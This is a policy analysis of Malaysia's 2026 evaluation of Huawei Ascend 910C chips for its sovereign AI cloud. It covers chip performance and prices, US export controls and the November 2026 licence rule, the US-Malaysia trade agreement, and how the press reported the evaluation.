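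Chinese companies also wanted American chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to them, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The number delivered may be much lower, but the number approved in those six months exceeded the number of 910Cs that Huawei hoped to make in a year.

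US policy then pushed more of this demand towards Huawei. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, until Washington tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026. Reuters (2026) reported on 2 December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had responded by moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. The US rule, which had made Nvidia chips harder for Malaysia to obtain, may therefore have had the same effect on Huawei's.

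The 910C was probably easier to get than the 950DT, which Huawei did not expect to release until the last quarter of 2026. As the largest Chinese customers move to newer models, Huawei could offer more 910Cs abroad. But the 910C's price in China was still rising in September, which suggests that this had not yet happened.

### The 910C and Nvidia's chips

The figures below compare the 910C with two Nvidia chips on sale outside China in 2026, the older-generation H200 and the Blackwell-generation B200. They come from Nvidia's specifications and from technical descriptions of the 910C. They are maximum speeds, and real programs run slower.

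| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 800 trillion | 128 GB | 3.2 TB per second |
| Nvidia H200 | about 990 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2,250 trillion | up to 192 GB | up to 8 TB per second |

The 910C is fairly close to the H200 in computing speed and memory size, but the B200 is nearly three times as fast as the 910C. About 1,070 B200s would match the combined 16-bit speed of 3,000 910Cs. The B200's lead grows when a model uses 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers, as many now do to save time and memory, because the 910C has no circuits for calculating with them directly.

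Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. It used more than five times as many chips and drew about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's system, or roughly 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. At the same power per chip, 3,000 910Cs would draw about 4.4 megawatts, which a large Malaysian data centre could supply, and 24,000 would draw about 35 megawatts.

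The newer chip, the 950DT, would help mainly with memory. Huawei lists it with 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second, according to 观察者网's Chinese-language report *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. That is a little more memory than the H200 has, but the memory is slower.

Huawei's software is harder to compare because it can't be measured with a single number. A Chinese technology executive quoted by IEEE ComSoc considered Nvidia's CUDA software and its community of developers a bigger advantage than Nvidia's chips. In 2025 Huawei promised to publish the code of CANN, its own toolkit, and to spend 15 billion yuan a year for five years on open-source computing and on attracting developers. Open code would let Telekom Malaysia's engineers study and fix some problems themselves, but it would not give them programs tested over many years or colleagues who had already seen the same faults.

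#### Running models and training them

These weaknesses matter much less for running a finished model than for training one. One eight-chip 910C server can hold the full DeepSeek R1, so 375 servers could run 375 separate copies, and if one server failed, the others would keep running. Engineers also have to convert and tune a model only once before thousands of officials use it.

Training uses all the chips on one job for weeks, so one slow link or failed chip can delay the rest. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months. The rated 16-bit computing power of 3,000 910Cs is slightly higher than that cluster's. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers helping on site.

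Huawei trained one of its own large Pangu models on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so training on them is possible, but its engineers know the hardware far better than a new customer would. In September 2026, leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips and used more domestic chips to run the trained models, The Straits Times reported.

The 910C would therefore be a reasonable choice if Malaysia mainly wanted to use existing models to translate documents, search government files and answer questions from the public. It would be riskier for training a large Malaysian model from scratch. Adapting an existing model to Malay and local material falls between the two, because it needs far fewer chips than training from scratch but still needs reliable training software.

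### Huawei's search for foreign buyers

By August 2026, Huawei had been trying to sell Ascend chips abroad for more than a year without completing a deal. In 2025 it offered a couple of thousand processors to potential buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The offer excluded the 910C because Huawei was making too few. Malaysia's evaluation included the 910C a year later, which suggests that supply had improved or that Huawei had become more willing to sell scarce chips abroad.

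Huawei's bid in Egypt is the best available guide to what it might offer Malaysia. The Egyptian government invited bids for AI data centres for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*, an Arabic-language report by الاقتصادية. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training models and another 600 chips, either the same kind or the older 910B, for running them. It promised to finish in 12 months.

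By Stan's account, the 2,008 chips on offer were together roughly as capable as a few hundred of Nvidia's best. The offer was two-thirds the size of Skyvast's 3,000-chip plan. Huawei was evidently willing to promise scarce new chips to a foreign government, but in quantities that would hardly affect its Chinese customers. A Malaysian order for a few thousand chips would fit that pattern, but one for 24,000 would be far larger than any offer Huawei is known to have made abroad.

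The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met American data centre developers. Egypt soon announced a $1 billion AI data centre with Nvidia technology, which *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) treated as an American win.

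The deal was a win for Nvidia, but it may not have settled the tender. Vodafone Business, the African technology company Cassava and the Egyptian manufacturer Elsewedy Electric agreed on 8 September to build the centre, according to *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026). They planned to sell computing to businesses, and nothing in the announcement connects their venture to the government contract that Huawei wanted. Lee puts the centre's size at 200 megawatts and Williams at 20 initially, so the larger figure may be a long-term target. Later in September, Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and startups, according to *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). Nobody has reported that Egypt accepted or rejected Huawei's bid.

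Egypt's experience shows that a government can attract American attention by considering Huawei. Malaysia could expect similar attention whether or not it intended to buy the chips.

### The claim of steep discounts

Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) attributed part of Huawei's appeal to "steep discounts" during a global memory shortage, but gave no price, percentage or source for them. TNW, summarising the same Bloomberg report, said Malaysia's reason was data, not price. No price that Huawei offered Malaysia is publicly known.

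Three days after Semafor's article, Reuters reported that Huawei was charging more in China. A 910C board cost more than 110,000 yuan (about $16,400), up from about 90,000 at the start of the year, and the 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan, up 20% to 50% in two months. These increases make it unlikely that Huawei was cutting prices generally. It could still have offered Malaysia a special price, and its chips could still have been cheaper than Nvidia's, which were also becoming more expensive.

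The 910C's lower price per chip also brings little or no saving per calculation. The B200 is about 2.8 times as fast, so at the Chinese price of $16,400, the 910C is cheaper per 16-bit calculation only if a B200 costs more than about $46,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Even after a 15% increase, the top of that range would just reach $46,000. The 910C compares better on memory size, which helps an operator that wants to load large models and serve a modest number of users.

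At that price, 3,000 chips would cost about $49 million, a tenth of Malaysia's budget for the programme, and 24,000 would cost about $390 million, four-fifths of the budget. A discount would matter a great deal for the larger order. On the smaller one, it would save at most a few per cent of the total budget, and Malaysia could easily spend that on extra electricity, converting software or managing the legal risk under US export rules.

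Huawei would have a strategic reason to sell cheaply. It leads a campaign, backed by the Chinese government, to export Chinese AI technology, and TNW judged that a government willing to be named as a customer would be worth more to Huawei than the 2 billion ringgit. Huawei might therefore accept a loss on a small order, but it would have less reason to discount a large one, because Chinese companies would pay full price for the same chips.

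## Malaysia's dependence on US chips and trade terms

While Malaysia's government evaluated Huawei's chips for one programme, much of the country's data centre industry depended on American ones. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) put data centre and cloud investment in Malaysia at 123.5 billion ringgit for the first nine months of 2026, more than 60 times the budget of the sovereign AI programme. The US government could make Nvidia chips harder to get or raise tariffs on Malaysian exports, but could also offer easier licences and financing.

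### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, most Malaysian companies could buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule extended the licence requirement worldwide, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains. Eighteen close allies kept nearly free access, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred. Malaysia was in the large group between them, with a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027.

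The rule offered several ways to exceed the cap. According to the White House's summary at the time, orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A company that met US security and reporting standards could apply for "validated" status and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, and a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its national cap. Telekom Malaysia could have applied for validated status. The rule would therefore have allowed a large Malaysian AI industry, but the US government would have had to approve most of its growth.

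Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, so the cap never applied to shipments to Malaysia. But BIS left the text in its regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts still applied.

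It was unclear whether Chinese companies with offices in Malaysia needed a licence for advanced US chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), confirming that a company with a Chinese parent needed one wherever it was located. The requirement dated from 2023, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the confusion to the rollback of the Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been getting advanced processors through operations in countries like Malaysia.

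### Nvidia chips reaching China

Some chips reached China through smuggling. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving about $390 million worth of servers, which had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. Singapore's government did not know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and alleged that 400 A100s, an older model, had already reached China. That is far fewer than a leading AI developer needs, but other shipments may have gone undetected.

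Chinese companies could also use the chips without moving them. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the data on the drives to train AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips, then took the results home. Renting computing power this way was generally legal under US rules at the time, so better customs inspections would not have stopped it.

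Malaysia first responded by promising to monitor shipments. In March 2025, then trade minister Tengku Zafrul Aziz told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to track every shipment of Nvidia chips and make sure that servers reached their intended data centres. He had formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. When the suitcase story appeared in June, his ministry (MITI) said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, the country's export control law.

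On 4 July Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later MITI introduced its permit requirement for high-performance US-origin AI chips, effective immediately.

### How the permit works

MITI based the permit on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. An exporter who knows or has reason to suspect that such goods are meant for a "restricted activity" must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping. The Act defines restricted activity as support for weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in such support.

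MITI's announcement was much broader than section 12, because it covered every shipment of the chips, whatever their use. A trader caught sending Nvidia servers to a Chinese internet company could argue that section 12 did not apply because nobody involved had anything to do with weapons. The ministry said it was also considering adding the chips to the strategic items list, which would give the requirement a firmer basis, since listed goods need a permit however the buyer uses them. The term "US-origin" is also open to dispute. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so a customs officer might well record a different origin.

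The permit also applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. A company importing them for its own data centre needs no permit, so the authorities have no record of who has them. On 1 December 2026, twenty months after Zafrul's promise, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the US rules for this reason, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) adds that he wanted the importers' names to prevent illegal re-exports to China.

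### The trade agreement and Huawei

Trump and Anwar signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. MITI presents the agreement on its website as a way to protect exports to the United States, Malaysia's third-largest trading partner, after it raised tariffs. The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) also contains a section on economic and national security, with several clauses that could affect a purchase from Huawei.

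Article 5.2 commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them. This is stronger than MITI's May 2025 promise to follow "applicable" export control laws. Washington could argue that its rules already prohibit using the 910C, and that a state-backed purchase would undermine them. Malaysia could reply that the article is about regulating trade in sensitive technology through Malaysia's own laws, and that a purchase from China is an import. Backfilling usually means selling to a customer whom American companies may no longer supply, which Telekom Malaysia (TM) would not be doing. The commitment not to "undermine" US controls is harder for Malaysia to argue against, because the word could cover almost anything that weakens them.

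The second paragraph of the same article is the most relevant to Huawei. It requires Malaysia to cooperate "with a view to restricting transactions of its nationals" with companies on the Entity List, which includes Huawei. The list restricts supplies to a company, whereas "transactions" could include buying from it. But Malaysia promised only to cooperate towards restrictions, within its own law. A ban on buying from Huawei would also cover U Mobile's network and TM's cloud platform, and it is hard to believe that Anwar thought he was signing such a ban.

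Article 5.1 requires Malaysia to adopt a measure of "equivalent restrictive effect", or agree a timetable for one, if the United States limits imports from a third country on economic or national security grounds and notifies Malaysia. The article covers tariffs as well as bans, so the United States could ask Malaysia to match a measure like its January 2025 increase in the tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50%. A Malaysian tariff would make Huawei's chips more expensive without prohibiting them, and complete servers might fall into another customs category. The export control guidance on the 910C would not trigger the article because it is not an import restriction. The text also requires the concern behind a US measure to be "shared", which Malaysia could dispute.

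Under Article 6.2, state-owned or state-controlled companies must buy on commercial grounds and must not discriminate against US goods. TM might count as state-controlled, although the state's investment fund owns only about a fifth of it and the finance ministry's influence comes partly from a special share. TM would comply with the article if it chose Huawei on price and performance, but probably not if ministers told it to buy Chinese chips to balance American influence. This may help explain the government's reported view that the choice of chips was purely commercial.

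The main articles contain no list of trusted suppliers and no ban on Huawei. Article 5.3 forbids Malaysia from buying nuclear reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from "certain countries", unless it has no comparable alternative. The negotiators could have drafted a similar ban for chips but did not.

These arguments about wording would be of limited use in a dispute because the agreement sets up no court or panel. Under Article 7.4, a government that believes the other has broken a commitment can act under its own law and must seek consultations first only "when practicable". In effect, Washington could decide for itself that a Huawei purchase was a breach and raise tariffs in response.

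### Whether the agreement was in force

When Bloomberg asked about Malaysia's interest in Huawei in September 2026, a State Department spokesperson called the country an important partner and pointed to the trade agreement, according to Deccan Chronicle. The agreement was almost certainly not in force at the time. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described it as unratified on 23 June. On 15 July, Johari was still promising to involve members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Bloomberg's report came out 54 days later, so the 60 days would not have passed even if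 Malaysia had ratified the agreement on 15 July. There is no sign that the governments agreed on an earlier date.

Malaysia was therefore not yet bound by the clauses on export controls and the Entity List. A state that has signed a treaty is generally expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it, but one order of computers would hardly do that. The spokesperson's reference is better read as a reminder of what Malaysia could lose.

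Tariffs were a more immediate concern. The agreement had set a US rate of 19% for Malaysian goods, but in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them. In July the administration imposed a new 10% tariff on 60 countries for failing to ban imports made with forced labour, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia among 60 nations hit by new 10pct US tariff* (2026). Yusof (2026) explained in *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that Malaysia's rate was lower than some of its neighbours' because it had promised reforms, and that a separate US investigation into industrial overcapacity could raise it.

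Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reported that by late November US negotiators had named a tariff range of 18% to 25%. Johari wanted a total of no more than 19% and expected talks to continue into the first quarter of 2027. Malaysia's exports to the United States were worth about 199 billion ringgit in 2024, so each percentage point of tariff on all of them would come to roughly 2 billion ringgit a year, as much as the entire sovereign AI programme. American importers would pay the tariff, and some goods may be exempt, but Malaysian exporters would still lose sales or have to cut prices. The tariffs in place by autumn 2026 had done little visible damage. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026) put two-way trade at 378.7 billion ringgit for the first nine months of the year, up 39.6%. That growth gave Malaysia more reason to avoid a quarrel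 during the talks.

### American AI packages

Washington could also offer help with financing. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, servers, cloud services, models, security and applications for uses such as health care or education, and federal agencies could support the chosen packages with loans, loan guarantees, investment or technical help. Deccan Chronicle reported in September 2026 that the administration was still working on packages for developing countries, "with possible US government financing". In the trade agreement, the United States also promised that its export bank and its development finance agency would consider supporting investment in Malaysia.

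A US package could offset some of Huawei's advantages, especially if Huawei offered cheap hardware or offered to build the whole system. It would suit Malaysia less well if an American company ran the cloud, because US authorities could then demand the government's data under the CLOUD Act. A package of Nvidia or AMD hardware for TM to operate would avoid most of that problem, but US cloud companies that might otherwise join a bid would gain less from it.

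### The restrictions of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS restored much of the control it had given up when it dropped the Diffusion Rule, but for fewer countries. Its new licence requirement for advanced AI chips covers Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers applies only if the exporter reports the shipment.

The new rule also covers rented computing power. A company needs a licence to supply chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H200s or 330 B200s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them. Data centres that were already above the threshold have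 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise, they face restrictions on future supplies. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

Johari said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply, AsiaOne reported, but his ministry did not yet know exactly what compliance involved. It was asking US officials about the licences and about services to third parties, and would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially set out the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). An American cloud company's data centre can probably operate much as before, while a Malaysian operator that built for Chinese customers may lose both its chips and its tenants. Mustaffa reported that investors and lenders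 were reassessing the risks.

The government also started looking into the smuggling allegations. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported on 19 November that customs and enforcement agencies would help review past shipments. No findings were public by early December.

Anwar told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in the country by American companies be exported only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. It is unclear which US condition he meant, because the changes Morrison Foerster lists concern chips going into data centres and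 the rules for chip factories, not where Malaysian-made chips may be sold. He may have been describing a demand from the trade talks. He did not mention buying Huawei's chips, but since he refused to shut Chinese chipmakers out of the country, he is unlikely to promise never to buy from one. Five days later, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026), he called the US restrictions worrying but under control and said Johari and another minister would assess their impact.

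### A deterrent and a reason to diversify

Malaysia has good reason to want a second supplier. Between January 2025 and November 2026, US policy on chip exports to Malaysia went from caps to almost open sales and then to licences, and Malaysia had no say in the changes. AMD's chips come under the same US rules as Nvidia's, so among the large suppliers, only a Chinese one could keep delivering if the United States stopped exports.

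The November rule strengthened this argument, especially for the sovereign AI programme. Microsoft can bring Nvidia chips into Malaysia under the exclusion for American companies, but TM, which the government chose to keep its data out of American control, needs a licence.

If Malaysia bought Huawei's 910Cs as insurance against losing access to US chips, the purchase could itself cause that loss, because BIS might respond by refusing licences for Nvidia chips. A few thousand Huawei accelerators could run some government services but could not supply an industry that attracts tens of billions of dollars a year. Many of that industry's customers would not want Huawei's chips, since their software is written for Nvidia's.

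The exclusion also makes an American threat to cut off chips more believable. Before November 2026, a cutoff would have hurt Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which had committed billions of dollars to data centres in Malaysia, and they would have fought it in Washington. BIS can now refuse a licence to TM or another Malaysian operator while American companies keep receiving chips.

The November rule cannot explain why Malaysia was considering Huawei in September. The cap on chip access in early 2025 and the draft rule that July might explain it, but Bloomberg's sources cited control over data and did not mention a fear of losing Nvidia's chips. Concern about supply is therefore a plausible motive, but there is no direct evidence for it.

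Malaysia's dependence probably discourages a large purchase from Huawei more than it encourages one. American retaliation would hurt exporters and data centre operators across the country, while the purchase would benefit a single programme. An evaluation, however, costs little and may bring a better American offer, as Egypt's experience suggests. A small Huawei system for less sensitive work would give TM's engineers some practice with an alternative, but BIS could treat even that as a violation, and Malaysia would be taking the risk during tariff talks.

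## The September 2026 evaluation and what followed

On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C for its 2 billion ringgit sovereign AI programme. The government had not chosen a supplier, and the number of chips it would buy was unclear. By 6 December it had not announced a decision.

### Who told Bloomberg what

Faris Mokhtar, Mackenzie Hawkins and Niki Koswanage wrote the report, according to TNW. Almost everything in it about Malaysia's plans comes from people who knew of the discussions but weren't authorized to speak about them publicly. The table groups the main points by source, based on the Deccan Chronicle reprint.

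| Source | What Bloomberg attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Unnamed people familiar with the matter | Malaysia is seriously evaluating the 910C; Telekom Malaysia (TM) is the key operator; the government is discussing a second tender; Malaysian security officials will visit Washington; some US officials are frustrated about the chance to compete |
| One unnamed person familiar with conversations in Anwar's administration | The government regards the decision as purely commercial |
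| One unnamed US official | American technology is unmatched, and promoting AI exports is a top priority |
| A State Department spokesperson | Malaysia is an important partner; untrusted suppliers threaten infrastructure and national security |
| The Prime Minister's Office, the digital ministry, TM, Huawei, Nvidia and AMD | No response |

Only the State Department commented officially, and its spokesperson neither named Huawei nor confirmed the evaluation. Bloomberg did not list MCMC, the regulator that holds the programme's money, among the bodies it had asked for comment.

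Bloomberg also did not say whether its main sources were Malaysian or American. The sources described frustrations in Washington as well as plans in Kuala Lumpur, so some were probably close to the US side. American officials who opposed the purchase had a reason to publicise it before the Malaysian visit, and so did Malaysian officials who hoped for a better American offer. Either motive could have led a source to overstate how close Malaysia was to choosing Huawei, though that does not make the account false.

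The phrase "leaning toward" comes from Bloomberg's opening sentence, which has no attribution. Bloomberg attributed to its sources the claim that Malaysia was "seriously evaluating" the hardware, which is weaker because a buyer can seriously evaluate a product and then reject it.

Other outlets repeated the story without confirming it. In *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, Wang (2026) noted that nobody had announced a choice of supplier. In *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*, Kannan (2026) added that Teo's office had retracted her 2025 remarks "following US pushback", whereas Bloomberg reported only that the office gave no explanation.

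TNW acknowledged that it had not verified the report, but wrote that this time the government "is not distancing itself". In fact, the government had not replied. This differed from May 2025, when Teo's office retracted her remarks as soon as Bloomberg asked about them. The silence may mean that the government stood by the evaluation, or only that no minister had publicly said anything that needed retracting.

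### Why the 910C and not the 950

Bloomberg's sources said Malaysia was considering the 910C rather than the more advanced Ascend 950 line, which remained in limited production. Huawei had offered 950-series chips to Egypt, but it gave itself 12 months to finish that project. Malaysia, eleven months after announcing its cloud, may have wanted chips that Huawei could ship at once. The 910C also had a longer record in Chinese data centres, which would matter to an operator with no experience of Ascend chips.

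TNW called the choice "neither random nor innocent", because Washington had singled out the 910C. Availability is the simpler explanation, since the US guidance presumably covers the 950 too, so choosing the 950 would not have reduced the legal risk.

The number of chips matters as much as the model. Wang illustrated the story with Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a system that holds up to 384 of the 910C chips. At the September price in China, the chips for one full system would cost about $6.3 million, little more than 1% of the programme's budget. Eight full systems would hold 3,072 chips, slightly more than Skyvast had planned to install. Nobody has reported that Malaysia is considering this system, but Bloomberg described Huawei's hardware as the programme's "backbone", which suggests something larger than a trial.

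### A purchase, a second tender or a mixture

TM's quickest option would be to buy the chips from Huawei, but that would not address an American complaint that US companies had not had enough opportunity to compete.

Malaysia could answer that complaint with a second tender. Bloomberg's sources said the government was discussing a process in which "the likes of Nvidia" could compete more directly for the contract. They did not make clear whether bidders would supply TM or replace it. Supplying TM is more likely, because the government chose a Malaysian operator to keep its data away from US courts.

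The conditions of such a tender could largely decide the winner. Points for compatibility with existing AI software, or for computing power per unit of electricity, would favour Nvidia. Points for working with TM's current cloud software, or for a guaranteed delivery date, could favour Huawei. Huawei would struggle if bidders had to show that their hardware broke no foreign export law, because the US government presumes that the 910C was produced in breach of US export law. Such a condition would not be a surprise, since the trade ministry (MITI) said in May 2025 that any public AI project must pass legal and reputational checks.

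If Huawei won a second tender fairly, Washington could no longer complain about competition, but it would still object over export controls and intelligence material. A second tender would therefore have limited benefit for Malaysia unless an American supplier won it.

By late November an American supplier might also have had trouble delivering. *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia* (Liew, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with Nvidia's chips, had informed their customers. The halt followed the new US licence rule. TM could apply for a licence, and the US government would have good reason to grant one if the alternative was Huawei. Until it did, Nvidia's partners would struggle to promise TM a delivery date,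 and the government would be limiting the competition its own officials had asked for.

A mixed system is also possible, although Bloomberg did not report that Malaysia was considering one. TM already runs Nvidia chips and could add Huawei's. The government was encouraging local telecommunications companies to propose broader AI frameworks with foreign partners, so Huawei could supply the hardware while other companies supplied models or applications.

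Using both makers' chips is fairly easy when each server answers requests separately, because DeepSeek's published models run on both. It is much harder when one training job needs every chip, because the two makers use different software and different links between processors. TM would also need two sets of spare parts and engineers who knew both systems. A mixture would not avoid the export-control problem, because even one 910C raises it.

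### "Purely commercial"

One person familiar with conversations in Anwar's administration told Bloomberg that the government regarded any decision as purely commercial. That is hard to believe of the programme as a whole. The government wants the system to keep military and intelligence material in Malaysia, and Anwar has justified it by objecting to an American law. The government also planned to send national security officials to Washington to discuss the matter.

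The description makes more sense if it refers only to the chips. Once the government had chosen TM for reasons of data control, it could compare chipmakers on price, performance and delivery. TNW's conclusion that "the reason is data, not price" explains why Malaysia wants a sovereign cloud better than it explains why the cloud would need Huawei's chips.

Even then, the commercial case for Huawei is not obvious, since the 910C is cheaper but proportionately less powerful. TM's familiarity with Huawei's cloud software is a more convincing advantage, but TM would have to weigh it against the possible loss of American suppliers. A sound commercial comparison would include that risk, so the government cannot keep US policy out of the decision by calling it commercial.

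The phrase could also help Malaysia defend either choice. The government could tell Washington that it picked Huawei after comparing offers, not to take China's side, or tell Beijing that it picked Nvidia because Huawei's offer was not good enough, without admitting to American pressure. It could also use the phrase to drop the Huawei plan without another public retreat like the one in 2025. The trade agreement with the United States, if Malaysia ratifies it, will require state-controlled companies to buy on commercial grounds.

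Anwar used similar language about other disputes that autumn. On 1 December he told parliament that if China imposed export conditions on its own companies, it was a matter for "private companies", not the government, The Straits Times reported. In an interview published on 24 November, he said foreign investors who wanted government help to protect their supply chains would have to pay for it: "We are getting smart as a business." Reuters' account of the interview appears in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026).

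This defence was more plausible for Skyvast in 2025, when MITI could say that the chips were a private company's choice. In 2026 the government was paying for the system and, by Bloomberg's account, had selected the operator itself.

### Would Malaysia be the first?

Bloomberg wrote that a Malaysian purchase would be the "first known instance" of a government outside China officially choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones. Semafor kept the word "known", but Kannan wrote that Malaysia would be the first, without that qualifier.

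No other government is publicly known to have chosen Ascend chips for a national AI system. Egypt has not announced that it accepted Huawei's bid, and Skyvast's 2025 project was private.

Without the qualifications, the claim is harder to defend. Since 2018 Huawei has also made a small Ascend chip, the 310, for tasks such as analysing camera footage. A government that bought a Huawei surveillance system may have acquired some 310s without comparing accelerators. Governments also don't publish everything they buy for their security services.

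If Huawei beat Nvidia in an open tender, Malaysia would clearly have chosen Chinese chips over American ones. That claim would be much weaker if TM bought both, or turned to Huawei because Nvidia could not deliver. As of early December, Malaysia had not publicly done any of these things.

### From the Washington visit to December

Bloomberg's sources expected officials from Malaysia's national security council to travel to Washington later in September. Neither government is known to have publicly confirmed that the visit took place or described its outcome.

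Neither TM nor Huawei is known to have commented publicly on the evaluation. In October, TM welcomed the government's 2027 budget, including its support for AI, cloud services and cybersecurity, according to Telecompaper's *TM welcomes Malaysia's Budget 2027 measures to expand connectivity, digital infrastructure*.

The clearest development came on 18 November, when Anwar and Trump announced US cooperation on the sovereign cloud and an American offer of $50 million, about a tenth of the programme's budget. It is unclear how much of the money, if any, would pay for chips. The full amount would buy almost 1,100 of Nvidia's B200s at $46,000 each, which together would be roughly as fast as 3,000 910Cs.

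Bernama reported that US companies could take part under Malaysian procurement rules, which suggests that Malaysia still had contracts to award. No tender notice is publicly known, and this report is the closest thing to public confirmation of a second tender. The announcement did not exclude Huawei, but Washington is unlikely to help pay for a system built on chips that it believes violate US rules. A cloud running entirely on Huawei hardware therefore looked less likely after 18 November than it had in September.

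Malaysia then showed that it would act on at least some American blacklists. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Mustaffa reported that MITI, through its investment agency, told data centre operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry said Malaysia would not let itself become "a channel to circumvent export controls".

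Huawei has been on the US trade blacklist since 2019, yet Malaysia has issued no similar instruction about it, and TM uses Huawei's technology. The US government suspects Megaspeed of moving American chips to forbidden users, whereas Huawei would be selling its own chips. MITI's response shows that Malaysia was willing to help stop smuggling, but it is much weaker evidence that Malaysia would refuse Chinese hardware.

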